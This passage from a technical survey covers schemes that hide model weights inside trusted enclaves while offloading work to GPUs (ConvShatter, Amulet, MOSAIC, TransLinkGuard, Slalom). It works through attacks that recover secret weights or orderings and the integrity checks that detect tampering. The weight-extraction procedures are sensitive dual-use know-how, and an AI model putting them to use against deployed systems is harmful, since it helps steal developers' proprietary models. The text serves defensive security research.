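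For example, suppose the kernels are (1, 3), (2, 4) and (5, 2), the bases are (40, −20) and (−10, 60), and the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.2. The shared sum is (18, 2), and subtracting it from each kernel gives the altered kernels (−17, 1), (−16, 2) and (−13, 0). For the input (1, 1), the accelerator returns −16, −14 and −13 for the altered kernels and 20 and 50 for the bases. The TEE computes 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 20 once and adds it to each altered kernel's output, which gives 4, 6 and 7.

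The TEE also adds a random mask to the inputs, as in Slalom. The published steps are inconsistent about this mask. The preparation stage computes a correction for a single global mask, but the inference stage draws a new mask for each input, and each new mask would need its own correction. Reusing one mask would be unsafe, as it would be in Slalom.

Zheng and colleagues tested ConvShatter against an attacker who knows the scheme, has the public model and holds up to 10% of the training data. Using methods from the GroupCover paper, the attacker looks for clusters of unusual weights and compares columns by cosine similarity, then trains a copy of the model on the victim's answers. Zheng and colleagues report that this attacker's accuracy falls to random guessing. An attacker with that much data could normally do much better by fine-tuning the public model and ignoring the masked weights. The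 result therefore suggests that the masked weights misled this attacker, and it is weak evidence of how well ConvShatter would resist an attack designed for it.

Such an attack looks easy because the layer subtracts the same sum from every kernel, so the sum cancels when one altered kernel is subtracted from another. In the example, subtracting the first altered kernel from the second gives (1, 1), the difference between the true kernels. The bases and decoys do not affect the result.

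An attacker can also estimate the sum. Suppose the public kernels are (1.1, 2.9), (1.9, 4.1) and (5, 2.1). They average (2.67, 3.03), and the altered kernels average (−15.33, 1). The difference is (18, 2.03), almost exactly the secret sum. Adding it back to the altered kernels gives (1, 3.03), (2, 4.03) and (5, 2.03).

In a real layer, the attacker would also have to leave the bases and decoys out of the average and undo the shuffling. The altered kernels all carry the same shift, so they cluster together if the shift is large, and a small shift hides little. Removing the shift reveals every weight's value but not its position. If only the input channels are shuffled, as in the published steps, the attacker can match each channel with its public counterpart. The paper's text also describes shuffling the kernels, which would force the attacker to search for both orders at once. No published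 experiment tests this attack.

ConvShatter's general formula gives each kernel its own coefficients, which would prevent the simple cancellation. But the accelerator still holds the bases, so an attacker could find the space they span and remove each kernel's component in it. The TEE would also have to compute a separate combination for each output channel, which is why Zheng and colleagues share the coefficients in their efficient version.

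It is also unclear how much speed ConvShatter gains in return. According to the abstract, its overhead is 16% lower than that of comparable schemes, but the number still has a note beside it reminding the writers to replace it with the actual value.

### Sparse mixing on both sides

Zhou and colleagues designed their mixing masks after showing that Collapse defeats every cheap combination of the older ones. Their basic tool is a matrix of the form

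M = P₁D₁ + P₂D₂,

where P₁ and P₂ reorder columns and D₁ and D₂ scale them. Multiplying W by M makes each exposed column the sum of two scaled private columns. The TEE undoes this with the inverse M⁻¹, which must have the same form to be cheap.

This last requirement restricts the mixing more than is obvious from the formula. If exposed column 1 combines private columns 1 and 2, exposed column 2 combines 2 and 3, and so on around a long cycle, the inverse involves every column in the cycle. The inverse has only two terms per column when the private columns are mixed in pairs, with each pair producing two exposed columns, as in the example with (5, 11) and (5, 13). The mask is then group mixing with groups of two.

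Such a mask should be weak on its own against an attacker who has the public model. If the two private columns mixed into an exposed column are nearly orthogonal, at least one of them has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more with the exposed column. After finding the pairs, the attacker could recover about 95% of the private change in each column by the method above.

Zhou and colleagues also mix the rows. The TEE draws two such matrices, M_X and M_W, and exposes

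W̃ = M_X⁻¹ (W + L + S) M_W,

where L and S are the low-rank and sparse masks. It multiplies the input X by M_X before sending it. The accelerator then computes X M_X M_X⁻¹ (W + L + S) M_W, in which M_X cancels, and the TEE unmixes the columns and subtracts the effects of L and S. Each exposed entry now combines four entries of the private matrix, two rows by two columns, plus the masks. Projecting columns no longer works, because mixing the rows changes the space that a group of columns spans.

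The extra work for the TEE is moderate. Masking the weights and inputs of a BERT block took 139 milliseconds, compared with 67 for ArrowCloak. The measured total was lower, at 903 milliseconds against ArrowCloak's 923, because transfers and unmasking happened to take less time in that run.

Zhou and colleagues then ran Collapse on nine pairings of model and task, with the same settings as for the older schemes. The last column below gives the lowest surrogate accuracy among the older schemes.

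| Model and task | Black-box baseline | Mixing on both sides | Best older scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 68.44% | 53.40% | 89.44% |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 45.80% | 35.86% | 83.59% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 51.17% | 66.94% | 91.60% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 72.36% | 74.74% | 88.48% |
| Average of all nine | 62.40% | 62.23% | 89.67% |

The average almost equals the black-box baseline, but individual results vary widely. On ViT-Base the attack did 15 points worse than ignoring the exposed weights, and on SST-2 with the smaller Qwen model it did nearly 16 points better. An attacker could try both approaches, test them on his labelled examples and keep the better copy. If he always chose correctly, he would average 65.64%, about three points above the baseline. Some of that gain could come from differences between single runs.

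Zhou and colleagues say that they did not adapt the attack to the new masks, and they do not claim that the masks are secure in general. Collapse works by matching columns, which the new masks were built to prevent, so its failure was to be expected.

An adapted attack could start with the inputs. The accelerator receives XM_X, in which each column combines two columns of the true activations. Running the public model on the same text gives the attacker activations that resemble the private ones, at least in the early layers, before the effects of fine-tuning add up. With thousands of tokens, he can work out which two activation columns each exposed column combines, and in what proportions, which gives him M_X. Multiplying the exposed weights by M_X removes the row mixing and leaves (W + L + S)M_W.

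The column mixing, the low-rank mask and the sparse mask would remain. Column mixing is the weak mask already described, and the attacker might remove the low-rank mask by finding its dominant directions, as ArrowRevelio does. This attack is untested, and it would fail if the private activations differed too much from the public ones. The TEE could also block the attack with a fresh one-time mask on every input, but it would then have to prepare a correction that takes as much computation as the layer itself.

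### Amulet

*Amulet* (December 2025) describes a way to use dense mixing matrices, which hide much more than sparse ones. Undoing the mixing after every layer would be too much work for the TEE, so the accelerator passes masked activations from one layer to the next.

The TEE draws random invertible matrices P, Q₀, Q₁, Q₂ and so on. It replaces each weight matrix Wᵢ with Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢQᵢ. If the masked activations entering a layer are PXQᵢ₋₁, the accelerator's product is

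PXQᵢ₋₁ · Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢQᵢ = P(XWᵢ)Qᵢ.

The result is the correct output under the mask that the next weight matrix requires. The TEE masks the first input, adding a one-time random matrix for extra protection, and unmasks the final output. It exchanges data with the accelerator only twice per inference, however many layers the network has.

A dense mask gives wrong results at nonlinear steps such as ReLU because it mixes numbers together. ReLU turns −3 and 5 into 0 and 5, which add up to 5. If the mask adds the two numbers first, ReLU receives 2 and returns 2. Reordering the numbers avoids this problem because ReLU treats each one separately. The accelerator therefore replaces the dense mask with a secret reordering before ReLU and restores the dense mask afterwards, using conversion matrices that the TEE prepares in advance.

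Reordering alone would leave the activations readable, so *Amulet* first replaces each number with a small block of copies, each multiplied by a random positive factor. ReLU preserves these factors, and the accelerator removes them later. Similarly, in the attention step, masks on the queries and keys cancel when the accelerator multiplies them, and softmax then runs on scores whose rows and columns are in a secret order. After layer normalisation, the accelerator holds the true normalised activations, protected only by reordering.

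On a laptop with SGX and an NVIDIA RTX 2070 Super, the protected networks took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as unprotected ones on the GPU, but were eight to nine times as fast as inference inside the TEE. These times exclude preparing new random matrices for each inference, which took 0.7 seconds for BERT-Base and the smallest GPT-2 but under 0.01 seconds for the image networks AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-18. The conversion matrices also take space, increasing ResNet-152 from 223 MB to 677 MB.

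The argument for security consists of theorems and a comparison of weight distributions. According to the theorems, the masked weights and activations carry no information about each private weight matrix, even after many queries. The published evaluation covers speed, accuracy, preparation time and storage, but includes no attempt to steal a model.

The proofs assume that the masks are uniformly random invertible matrices, but the system draws their entries between −1 and 1, and no uniform distribution exists over all real matrices. If every weight in a matrix became 1,000 times larger, the masked weights would too, and an attacker would notice. Invertible masks also never change a matrix's rank.

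The treatment of attention contains a more serious problem. A transformer adds each block's input to its output, so both must carry the same mask, N. Attention has a matrix for the values, W_V, and one for the output, W_O. The accelerator holds N⁻¹W_VS and S⁻¹W_ON, where S is another secret matrix. Anyone can multiply the two and get

N⁻¹ (W_V W_O) N.

S no longer appears here. A matrix of this form has the same eigenvalues as W_VW_O, so its diagonal entries also have the same sum. For example, if W_VW_O has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and N has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the attacker computes the rows (−6, −4) and (16, 11). The diagonal entries still add up to 5. The masked weights therefore reveal exact information about the private ones. The theorems don't account for this because they treat each layer separately and assume that its masks are independent.

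With a public model, the attacker might go much further. *Amulet*'s matrix S mixes columns only within each attention head, one of the parallel parts of a transformer's attention. BERT-Base has 12 heads per block, so the attacker gets 12 relations that all involve the same N. If he substitutes the public weights for the private ones, each relation gives 589,824 approximate linear equations, so he would have about seven million equations to solve for the 589,824 unknown entries of N.

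After removing N, the attacker would still have to unmix the 64 columns in each head. The method for small groups would recover about 71% of each column's private change, since 1 − √(64/768) ≈ 0.71. This attack is also untested, and fine-tuning might distort the equations too much for an accurate solution. Networks without skip connections, such as VGG16, do not reuse a mask in this way.

### MOSAIC

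Another approach uses masks that look random to anyone who cannot solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Chiang, Zingg and colleagues released MOSAIC, a system of this kind, as a preprint on 31 July 2026. A post on zkSecurity's news site describes it as masking matrix multiplications for transformers with about 70 billion weights, with security based on Learning with Errors (LWE) and learning parity with noise. Braverman and Newman's trapdoored matrices rely on learning parity with noise.

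A mask based on learning with errors (LWE) is similar to the masks in LoRO and ArrowCloak, but it uses arithmetic modulo a large number and replaces their sparse part with small random errors in every entry. These errors hide the low-rank part, which an attacker can find in the other two schemes.

If the TEE does not remove the small errors, they add a little noise to every output. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing system, notes that MOSAIC's outputs contain noise. According to the zkSecurity post, MOSAIC still matched the unprotected model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A commenter on the post objected that one benchmark cannot show how the errors build up when a model writes long texts.

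*Maverick* reports an independent speed test of MOSAIC's code on one trusted and three untrusted NVIDIA H200 GPUs. MOSAIC needed three untrusted GPUs because its masked weights take up about 290 GB for a model with 70 billion weights, or about four bytes per weight instead of the usual two. The untrusted GPUs took 479 milliseconds per generated token and the trusted GPU took 43.

*Maverick* itself generated text 10 to 12 times as fast with one untrusted GPU, but its times exclude the preparation of masks, while MOSAIC's include it. The systems' guarantees also differ, since *Maverick* checks the untrusted GPU's results. MOSAIC's test used a trusted GPU, whereas ShadowNet and *Amulet* use a small processor in a phone or laptop. In that form, MOSAIC would help a data centre that has some confidential GPUs and wants to use ordinary ones as well, but it would not protect a model on a customer's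 own computer.

MOSAIC's security argument is a proof, which is stronger than a record of failed attacks because a valid proof would cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, including those that use a public model. GroupCover, ConvShatter and Zhou and colleagues' mixing masks have no such proof. They have resisted the attacks that their designers ran, but so had ArrowCloak before the ArrowRevelio attack.

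ArrowCloak's security argument also cited LWE, and Liu and colleagues found it invalid. MOSAIC's proof needs the same checks, and its security also depends on the sizes of the low-rank part and the errors. Increasing either makes LWE harder to solve, but a larger low-rank part gives the trusted processor more work, and larger errors add more noise to the answers.

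## Input masks drawn from a small stored set

*TransLinkGuard* keeps the weights in a secret order and masks the activations to hide that order. Saini and colleagues found that this protection fails if the TEE builds its masks from a small stored set of noise vectors.

### How TransLinkGuard masks and reorders

A transformer layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. In its simplest form, the feed-forward block multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result, a, by a second matrix, W_b.

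TransLinkGuard draws a secret order for each layer and reorders the weights before the model ships. The accelerator can run the attention block by itself, because the activations arrive in the same order as the rows of the weights and the two orders cancel. They cancel again in the first half of the feed-forward block, so the accelerator holds a unmasked and in its true order. The rows of W_b are in a different secret order, and the accelerator needs the TEE's help:

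1. The accelerator sends a to the TEE.
2. The TEE adds a random mask m, reorders the entries of a + m to match the rows of W_b, and sends them back.
3. The accelerator multiplies them by the reordered W_b, which gives aW_b + mW_b.
4. The TEE subtracts mW_b, adds the block's input, normalises the sum, and returns it in the next layer's order.

For example, let W_b have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), which the accelerator holds in swapped order, and let a be (5, 1). The true product aW_b is (8, 14). Working modulo 97, the TEE draws the mask m = (20, 30), adds it to a to get (25, 31), and swaps the entries to send (31, 25). The accelerator returns (21, 77). The TEE already has mW_b = (13, 63) and subtracts it to get (8, 14).

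The reordering also protects the mask, because without it the attacker could subtract a and read m.

The published overhead, less than 0.1% of the model's arithmetic, is far too small to include mW_b, which the TEE or the developer computes in advance. In LLaMA2-7B, one of the models tested, W_b holds about a fifth of the weights, so preparing the masks takes about a fifth as much arithmetic as running the model.

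### Ten stored vectors instead of fresh noise

Saini and colleagues measured the effect of having the TEE prepare each mask during inference. In LLaMA-3 8B, W_b has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, so for every token the TEE has to load this matrix and do about 59 million multiplications in each of the 32 layers.

The shortcut is to store K noise vectors n₁, …, n_K, together with their products n₁W_b, …, n_KW_b. For each activation, the TEE draws K random coefficients and computes

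m = α₁n₁ + … + α_Kn_K and mW_b = α₁(n₁W_b) + … + α_K(n_KW_b).

With K = 10, this takes about 184,000 multiplications per layer instead of 59 million.

| LLaMA-3 8B | Fresh noise | Ten stored vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in the TEE, per layer | 224 MB | 0.7 MB |
| Computing time, per layer and token | 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Time to the first token, 128-token prompt | 187 s | 3.61 s |
| Tokens per second, eight prompts at once | 0.5 | 18.6 |

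Saini and colleagues ran these tests with single-threaded code on a server with SGX and an NVIDIA A100. A TEE with several threads would reduce the 187 seconds, but fresh noise would still take over 300 times as much arithmetic.

The TEE's memory limits how many vectors it can store. With 128 MB of protected memory for all 32 layers, K can be at most about 56, and the TEE needs some of that space for other data.

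### All the noise lies in K dimensions

Every mask combines the same K vectors, so all the masks lie in a K-dimensional space. With K = 10, the noise covers only 10 of the activation's 14,336 dimensions. The attacker can learn which dimensions these are and then ignore them:

1. He sends the TEE an activation made up entirely of zeros. The TEE returns only the mask, in the secret order. He repeats this slightly more than K times.
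2. He works out the space that these samples span and builds a projection that turns everything in it into zeros.
3. He sends an activation with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. The projection removes the mask, and what remains shows where the TEE moved the 1.
4. He does the same for every other position.

For example, suppose activations have four entries and the TEE stores (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), so every mask has the form (α, β, α, β). If the TEE sends the entries in the secret order second, fourth, first, third, the mask reaches the accelerator as (β, β, α, α).

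The attacker sends zeros twice and receives, say, (30, 30, 5, 5) and (12, 12, 60, 60). In both, the first two entries are equal and so are the last two. He therefore subtracts the second entry from the first and the fourth from the third, which gives zero for every mask. He then sends (1, 0, 0, 0). With α = 20 and β = 70, the TEE returns (70, 70, 21, 20), and the differences are 0 and 1. Only a 1 in the third position can produce these differences, so the TEE moved the first entry there. Sending a 1 in the second, third and fourth entries in turn gives differences of (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), so the TEE moved those entries to the first, fourth and second positions.

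The attacker now knows the row order of W_b. To find the next layer's order, he sets the block's input to zero and repeats the procedure on the numbers the TEE returns in its last step. TransLinkGuard leaves the first layer's input in its true order, so he can start there and continue through the network. He needs no public model or labelled examples.

### Tests on larger models and stronger settings

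Saini and colleagues ran the attack on simulations of the protocol with K = 10. These are the times for one layer, using one processor thread.

| Model | Entries in the masked activation | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

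At this speed, all 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours. The 405B model, with 126 layers, would take about nine days, although Saini and colleagues expect parallel code to be much faster.

The attack recovers the weights exactly. The rebuilt LLaMA-3 8B matched the original's score of 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It also generated 240 tokens per second without the TEE, compared with 18 for the protected version.

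An attacker who doesn't know K can find it by counting independent samples. The count rises by one with each sample and stops at K. The attack succeeded every time with K samples, but it fails completely with fewer because some of the noise remains after the projection.

Saini and colleagues also tested two ways of strengthening the masks. In one, the TEE combined a random subset of the stored vectors for each mask. The masks still lay in the same K dimensions, so the attacker only needed more samples. In the other, the TEE stored more vectors. The attack took longer, in proportion to K, but was no less successful.

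No value of K makes this method both efficient and secure. To cover every dimension of the activation in LLaMA-3 8B, the TEE would need at least 14,336 stored vectors. Combining them would take about 264 million multiplications per token, 4.5 times as many as computing mW_b directly. The method saves work only when K is below about 3,200, and the noise then leaves more than three quarters of the dimensions unmasked.

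### Whether TransLinkGuard stores its noise

The TransLinkGuard paper describes a random mask that differs between inferences, even for identical activations, and whose effect the TEE or the developer can compute offline. It does not specify a stored set, so Saini and colleagues call their target a "TLG-like system". They argue that a TEE running a large language model has no practical alternative to reusing noise. They put TransLinkGuard among the schemes that would need to reuse noise to scale, and name SOTER, TSQP and Tempo as systems that explicitly reuse a stored set. SOTER and TSQP use the stored vectors to check the accelerator's results.

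Their argument is too strong for a device that is often idle, because the TEE can prepare true one-time masks between uses, as Slalom does. For LLaMA-3 8B, each token needs 4,096 stored numbers per layer, or about 0.5 MB for all 32 layers. At 70 milliseconds per layer, preparing one token's masks takes about 2.2 seconds. In eight idle hours, a device could prepare masks for about 12,900 tokens, or perhaps 9,700 words, and storing them would take 6.7 GB. This might suit someone who asks a few questions a day, but not a company that uses the model continuously.

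*DarKnight* (2020) notes that keeping such values encrypted outside the TEE, as Slalom does, adds the work of decrypting them after every linear step.

At least one published scheme reuses stored vectors, though to hide users' data instead of weights. *Slalom at the Carnival* (Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues, 2024) proposed building Slalom's masks from public vectors to speed up the preparation. The scheme's security rests on the subset-sum problem of finding which members of a list add up to a given total. *Maverick* reports that the version using vectors can leak linear information about the user's input.

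In the example with four entries, every mask has equal first and third entries, so an attacker can subtract the third entry of the masked input from the first to get the difference between those entries in the original input. The attacker doesn't need to know which stored vectors the TEE combined.

### Whether the attacker can choose the activations

The attack also assumes that the device's owner can choose an activation for the TEE to mask. TransLinkGuard's design allows this because the accelerator computes the activation a and passes it to the TEE. The owner controls the accelerator's memory and can replace a with zeros, and the published protocol has no check that would detect the change.

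An owner who only records would not send zeros. A TEE could also watch for suspicious inputs, and Saini and colleagues acknowledge that a system could limit or end a session after repeated zeros, but they did not study such defences. The attacker could avoid zeros by sending the same ordinary activation several times. Subtracting one reply from another removes the activation and leaves the difference between two masks, which lies in the same K-dimensional subspace.

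The attacker may not need to choose any activations. The accelerator holds every activation a both unmasked and in its masked, reordered form. Any 14,337 activations with 14,336 entries have some weighted combination that equals zero, and the same combination of their masked versions leaves only noise. Recording K more activations than there are entries gives K such combinations, which normally reveal the whole noise space. The attacker can then project the noise away and solve for the order from the same recordings.

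With K = 10, this takes 14,346 tokens, the same number as the published attack uses. That is roughly 11,000 words of ordinary text, which a monitor for unusual queries would not flag. Saini and colleagues did not test this version, but it uses the same linear algebra, and the TEE computes in whole numbers, so rounding errors don't affect it.

### Repairs and what they cost

Computing fresh noise during inference would stop the attack, but the first token would take 187 seconds. Saini and colleagues suggest having the developer's trusted server send the device single-use masks with their products. For LLaMA-3 8B, the products alone take up about 0.5 MB per token, so generating 20 tokens per second would need a connection of about 84 megabits per second. The server would also do nearly a quarter of the arithmetic needed to run the model. The user's data would stay on the device, but the model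 would no longer work offline.

*Maverick* instead uses a stored set so large that its vectors span the whole space. For activations with 16,384 entries, the set has 131,072 vectors, and each mask combines 154 of them at random. No projection removes all the noise, so an attacker would have to work out which vectors the mask contains. The masks' security depends on a form of learning parity with noise, the assumption behind Braverman and Newman's trapdoored matrices. *Maverick* describes the codes that generate its vectors as plausibly suited to this assumption but does not prove that they are.

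On a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, masking and unmasking took 3.3 milliseconds on one processor thread, compared with 135 milliseconds for the full multiplication. Preparing the tables for that matrix took 273 seconds, about half of it for the masks, but this only has to be done once. The method doesn't help with small matrices. At 512 rows and columns, masking took longer than the multiplication.

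Storage is the main obstacle to using this repair for secret weights. The table of products is eight times the size of the weight matrix, or about 1.8 GB per layer for W_b in LLaMA-3 8B and 57 GB for the whole model. *Maverick* is designed for public models, so anyone may see its table. In a system like TransLinkGuard, the table would reveal the weights, so the TEE would have to keep it secret. Encrypting it in ordinary memory would not be enough, because the device's owner could see which entries the TEE fetched for each mask. The table could fit in a server TEE with hundreds of gigabytes of memory, but not in a phone's TEE.

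*Practical Secure Delegated Linear Algebra with Trapdoored Matrices* (2025) proposes a similar fix. Averaged over many multiplications by the same m × n matrix, the trusted side's work per multiplication grows in proportion to (m + n)n^ε, where ε is a small positive number.

### Fresh masks would still leave a gap

Even perfect masks would probably not protect the weights of a LLaMA model in this design. As Saini and colleagues describe the LLaMA version, the TEE adds the block's input, h, to aW_b and returns the unmasked sum in the next layer's order, without normalising it. The accelerator therefore sees a, h in the current layer's order, and then the reordered sum.

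Each entry of the sum is a fixed combination of the 14,336 entries of a and the 4,096 entries of h, so an attacker who records about 18,400 tokens has enough equations to solve for all these combinations. The solution gives W_b with its columns in the order the next layer expects, and the rule for converting h from one order to the other. The attacker can then run the layer without using the TEE or learning the order of W_b's rows.

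TransLinkGuard considers an attacker who replaces the TEE's step with a trained substitute, and judges the attack impractical because the attacker would have to learn roughly a third of the network's parameters. In its tests on six pairings of model and task, the substitute's accuracy was at most 4.3 points above the black-box baseline. But that attacker trained on a small number of labelled examples, each of which gives one fact about a whole text, whereas each recorded token gives 4,096 equations about the missing matrix.

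No published experiment has tested the attack with recorded activations. It would be harder in models such as RoBERTa, where the TEE normalises the sum before returning it, which scales and shifts each token's numbers by unknown amounts. To block the attack in LLaMA models, the TEE would have to keep h and the returned sum masked as well. It would then need a correction for every weight matrix in the layer, not just W_b, and a way to run attention on masked queries and keys.

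## Checking the results the accelerator returns

A mask hides numbers from the accelerator's owner but doesn't stop him from changing them. In the earlier example of Slalom's input mask, the accelerator returns (53, 31), and the TEE subtracts its prepared correction, (96, 96), to get (54, 32) modulo 97. If the accelerator returns (54, 31) instead, the TEE gets (55, 32). The owner can add any number to the true product this way, even though he can't read it.

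### What a cheating accelerator gains

The simplest thing an attacker can gain by tampering with the accelerator's results is a wrong answer from the model. Shen and colleagues describe a competitor who spoils a model's answers to damage the developer's reputation, and an attacker who breaks into a self-driving car and alters its obstacle detector. Saini and colleagues add that subtle changes could get past a model's security filters or produce one particular misclassification. In the last layer of a classifier, the linear step produces one score per class, and adding a large number to one score makes the network choose that class every time, even if a one-time mask hides all the scores.

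When an owner tampers with a model on his own computer, often only he is misled by the altered answers. Tampering matters more when other people, such as a cloud service's customers, rely on the answers, or when the owner wants to stop the model from refusing some requests.

Tampering could also help the accelerator's owner steal the weights. In many schemes the TEE sends the result of the nonlinear step back unmasked, so the owner can see how the secrets change numbers the owner chose.

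For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The TEE multiplies the columns by 2 and 5 and swaps them, so the accelerator holds the rows (10, 2) and (20, 6). For the input (1, 1), the accelerator returns (30, 8), and the TEE swaps the numbers back and divides by the scales to get (4, 6). ReLU leaves them unchanged, so the accelerator receives (4, 6) for the next layer. The owner then repeats the input but returns (30, 10), and he receives (5, 6). Only the first number changed, so the second exposed column is the first true column. A change of 2 became a change of 1, so that column's scale is 2.

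In a BERT-sized layer with a 768-token text, the accelerator's owner could alter a different column in each row and compare the outcome with an honest run. If the altered numbers are positive after unmasking, the comparison gives him the whole order and every scale without needing a public base model.

An added mask is just as exposed. If the TEE subtracts XR and the owner returns the same large number c everywhere instead of the product, he receives c − XR, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. With enough independent inputs he can solve for R. Tampering is only modestly better than recording here. An owner who only records the true inputs and ReLU outputs can already solve for W, but ReLU hides the negative outputs from him, so if half the outputs are negative, tampering halves the number of tokens he needs.

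No published attack appears to have used false products in this way on scaled, reordered or low-rank masks. Researchers usually test these masks with passive attacks. Zhang and colleagues, for example, copied the exposed weights into a surrogate model and trained it on the victim's answers. In the closest published case, Saini and colleagues attacked a TransLinkGuard-like system by replacing activations with zeros and single ones to recover a secret order.

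Altering numbers inside an unmasked network can reveal weights even when the attacker sees only the final output. *SNIFF* (2020) describes a fault attack that flips the signs of numbers inside a running network and recovers the exact weights and biases of the last hidden layer. It applies to networks built on an existing feature extractor. A one-time mask would make this attack harder, because an attacker who can only add to a masked number can't reverse its sign without knowing its value.

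### What a check has to guarantee

The usual goal is to limit the chance that the TEE accepts a wrong answer. Tramèr and Boneh's definition of t-integrity requires that, for any input and any feasible cheating strategy, the probability that the TEE outputs a wrong answer without aborting is less than t.

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) studies a protocol in which a trusted party keeps the most important part of each weight matrix and an untrusted party computes with the rest. It defines t-integrity as a limit on the probability that the output is wrong given that the trusted party did not abort. No random check can meet this definition if it is taken literally. An untrusted party that always cheats will almost always cause an abort, but in the rare run that gets through, the output is almost certainly wrong. Tramèr and Boneh's definition avoids this problem because it limits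 the probability that such a run occurs. Jain and colleagues report that their protocol, which combines input masks with a randomised check, accepts a wrong answer with negligible probability.

### Freivalds' check

Rusins Freivalds published a fast test for matrix products in 1977, and Slalom is built around it. The TEE draws a secret column s of random numbers, one for each output of the layer, and computes Ws. When the accelerator returns y as the product xW, the TEE tests whether

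y · s = x · (Ws) (mod p).

A correct result always passes, because y · s is then xWs, which is the right side as well.

For example, if p = 97, W has rows (3, 5) and (7, 2), and s = (2, 9), the TEE computes Ws = (6 + 45, 14 + 18) = (51, 32). For the input row vector (4, 6), the correct product is (54, 32).

- The left side is 54 × 2 + 32 × 9 = 396, which leaves 8.
- The right side is 4 × 51 + 6 × 32 = 396, which also leaves 8.
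- For the false result (55, 32), the left side is 398, which leaves 10, so the TEE rejects it.

A false result y + e passes only if e · s = 0. In the example, e is (1, 0), so the result would have passed only if the first entry of s had been 0. An error of (1, 1) would pass only if the two entries of s added up to 0 or 97. In general, for any nonzero entry of e, exactly one value of the matching entry of s makes e · s zero once the other entries of s are fixed. A false result therefore passes for one in 97 of the possible secrets, whatever the error is. If the TEE draws the entries of s from a smaller set S, the chance is at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the size of the set.

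The owner can greatly increase this chance if he knows s. With s = (2, 9), he could add (9, −2) to the correct product and return (63, 30). Its dot product with s is also 396, so it passes the check. The TEE must therefore keep s secret.

### How Slalom uses the check

A one-in-97 chance of accepting a false result is far too high. Slalom's prime is about 16.8 million, so a single check could at best reduce that chance to about one in 16.8 million. Tramèr and Boneh run two checks on every layer, each with its own s, and draw the entries of s from the whole numbers between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹. Together, the two checks accept a false result less than once in 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) tries. For a network with 50 layers, they put the chance of accepting any wrong answer below one in 22 billion. They keep the entries of s smaller than the prime so that the TEE can add about 1,000 products in 64-bit floating-point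 numbers before taking a remainder.

Because the weights don't change between inferences, the TEE can compute Ws once and keep it. Each check takes one multiplication for each input value and one for each output value. For the BERT-sized layer and a 768-token text, that is 1.2 million multiplications, or 2.4 million for two checks, while computing the product takes 453 million.

Storing Ws matters even more when a language model generates one token at a time, because computing Ws afresh for a single row of input would take as many multiplications as computing xW. For the last feed-forward matrix of LLaMA-3 8B, which has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, two checks with a stored Ws take about 37,000 multiplications per token, while computing xW takes 59 million.

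The TEE can safely reuse s as long as s stays secret. A correct result passes for any value of s, so the owner learns nothing about s from seeing correct results pass. Over n checks with the same s, the chance that a false result gets through grows at most n-fold. If a device ran a million inferences through a 50-layer network with the same secrets, the owner would have 50 million chances to cheat, and the chance that any succeeded would still be below one in about 22,000. In practice the owner gets fewer chances, because the TEE can abort and draw a new s when a check fails.

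By the same argument, the TEE can use one s for all layers. For each layer, it then has to store only Ws, which has as many entries as the layer has inputs, and it no longer needs the weights. For VGG16, this reduces the TEE's memory from 550 MB to 36 MB with one check per layer. Two checks per layer would take about 73 MB, which still fits in the 128 MB that SGX reserved at the time.

The TEE can also check the outputs for a batch of inputs together, without preparing Ws. It multiplies each input by a secret random coefficient, adds up the results, runs the layer once on the sum, and compares the result with the same combination of the returned outputs. But this needs the weights and the whole batch in protected memory, so it worked poorly inside SGX.

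### The speed of checked inference

Tramèr and Boneh found that Slalom, with checks but no input masks, ran neural networks about 6 to 20 times as fast as the TEE alone.

| Network | Checks only | Checks and input masks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 times | 10.7 times |
| MobileNet | 3.6 times | – |
| MobileNet with fewer nonlinear steps | 6.4 times | 4.1 times |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | 6.6 to 14.4 times | 4.4 to 9.0 times |

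The standard MobileNet falls below the headline range because some of its layers take little more work than the checks. A depthwise layer with 3 × 3 kernels takes nine multiplications per output, while two checks take four. An ordinary convolution with 3 × 3 kernels and 512 output channels takes about 4,600 multiplications per input number, while the two checks take about four. Removing the nonlinear step between each depthwise layer and the layer after it lets the TEE check the pair as a single linear operation, which explains the higher speed in the third row.

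The speedup from checks alone doesn't come only from SGX's small memory. Outside SGX on the same processor, it reached 19.5 times for VGG16, almost the same as inside, and 8.9 times for MobileNet, more than inside.

SafetyNets, a cryptographic system from 2017, needs no TEE because the server sends a mathematical proof along with its answer. In its largest test, a four-layer speech-recognition network ran at about 13 inputs per second on a notebook computer. The same network ran at over 3,500 inputs per second inside Tramèr and Boneh's enclave, without a GPU.

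### Rounding makes honest results look false

Freivalds' check tests exact equality, but ordinary neural networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged because 16,777,217 can't be represented. Adding 1 twice therefore gives 16,777,216, but adding the two ones first and then the large number gives 16,777,218. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that such errors build up in convolutions, and that faster ways of computing the same convolution give different outputs. An honest GPU that adds up thousands of products in its own order would therefore fail an exact test.

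Slalom avoids this by converting values to whole numbers. When it only checks results, without masking, all the true values stay below 2²⁴, so the GPU can still use 32-bit arithmetic. Only the TEE needs 64-bit numbers, which it uses for the remainders.

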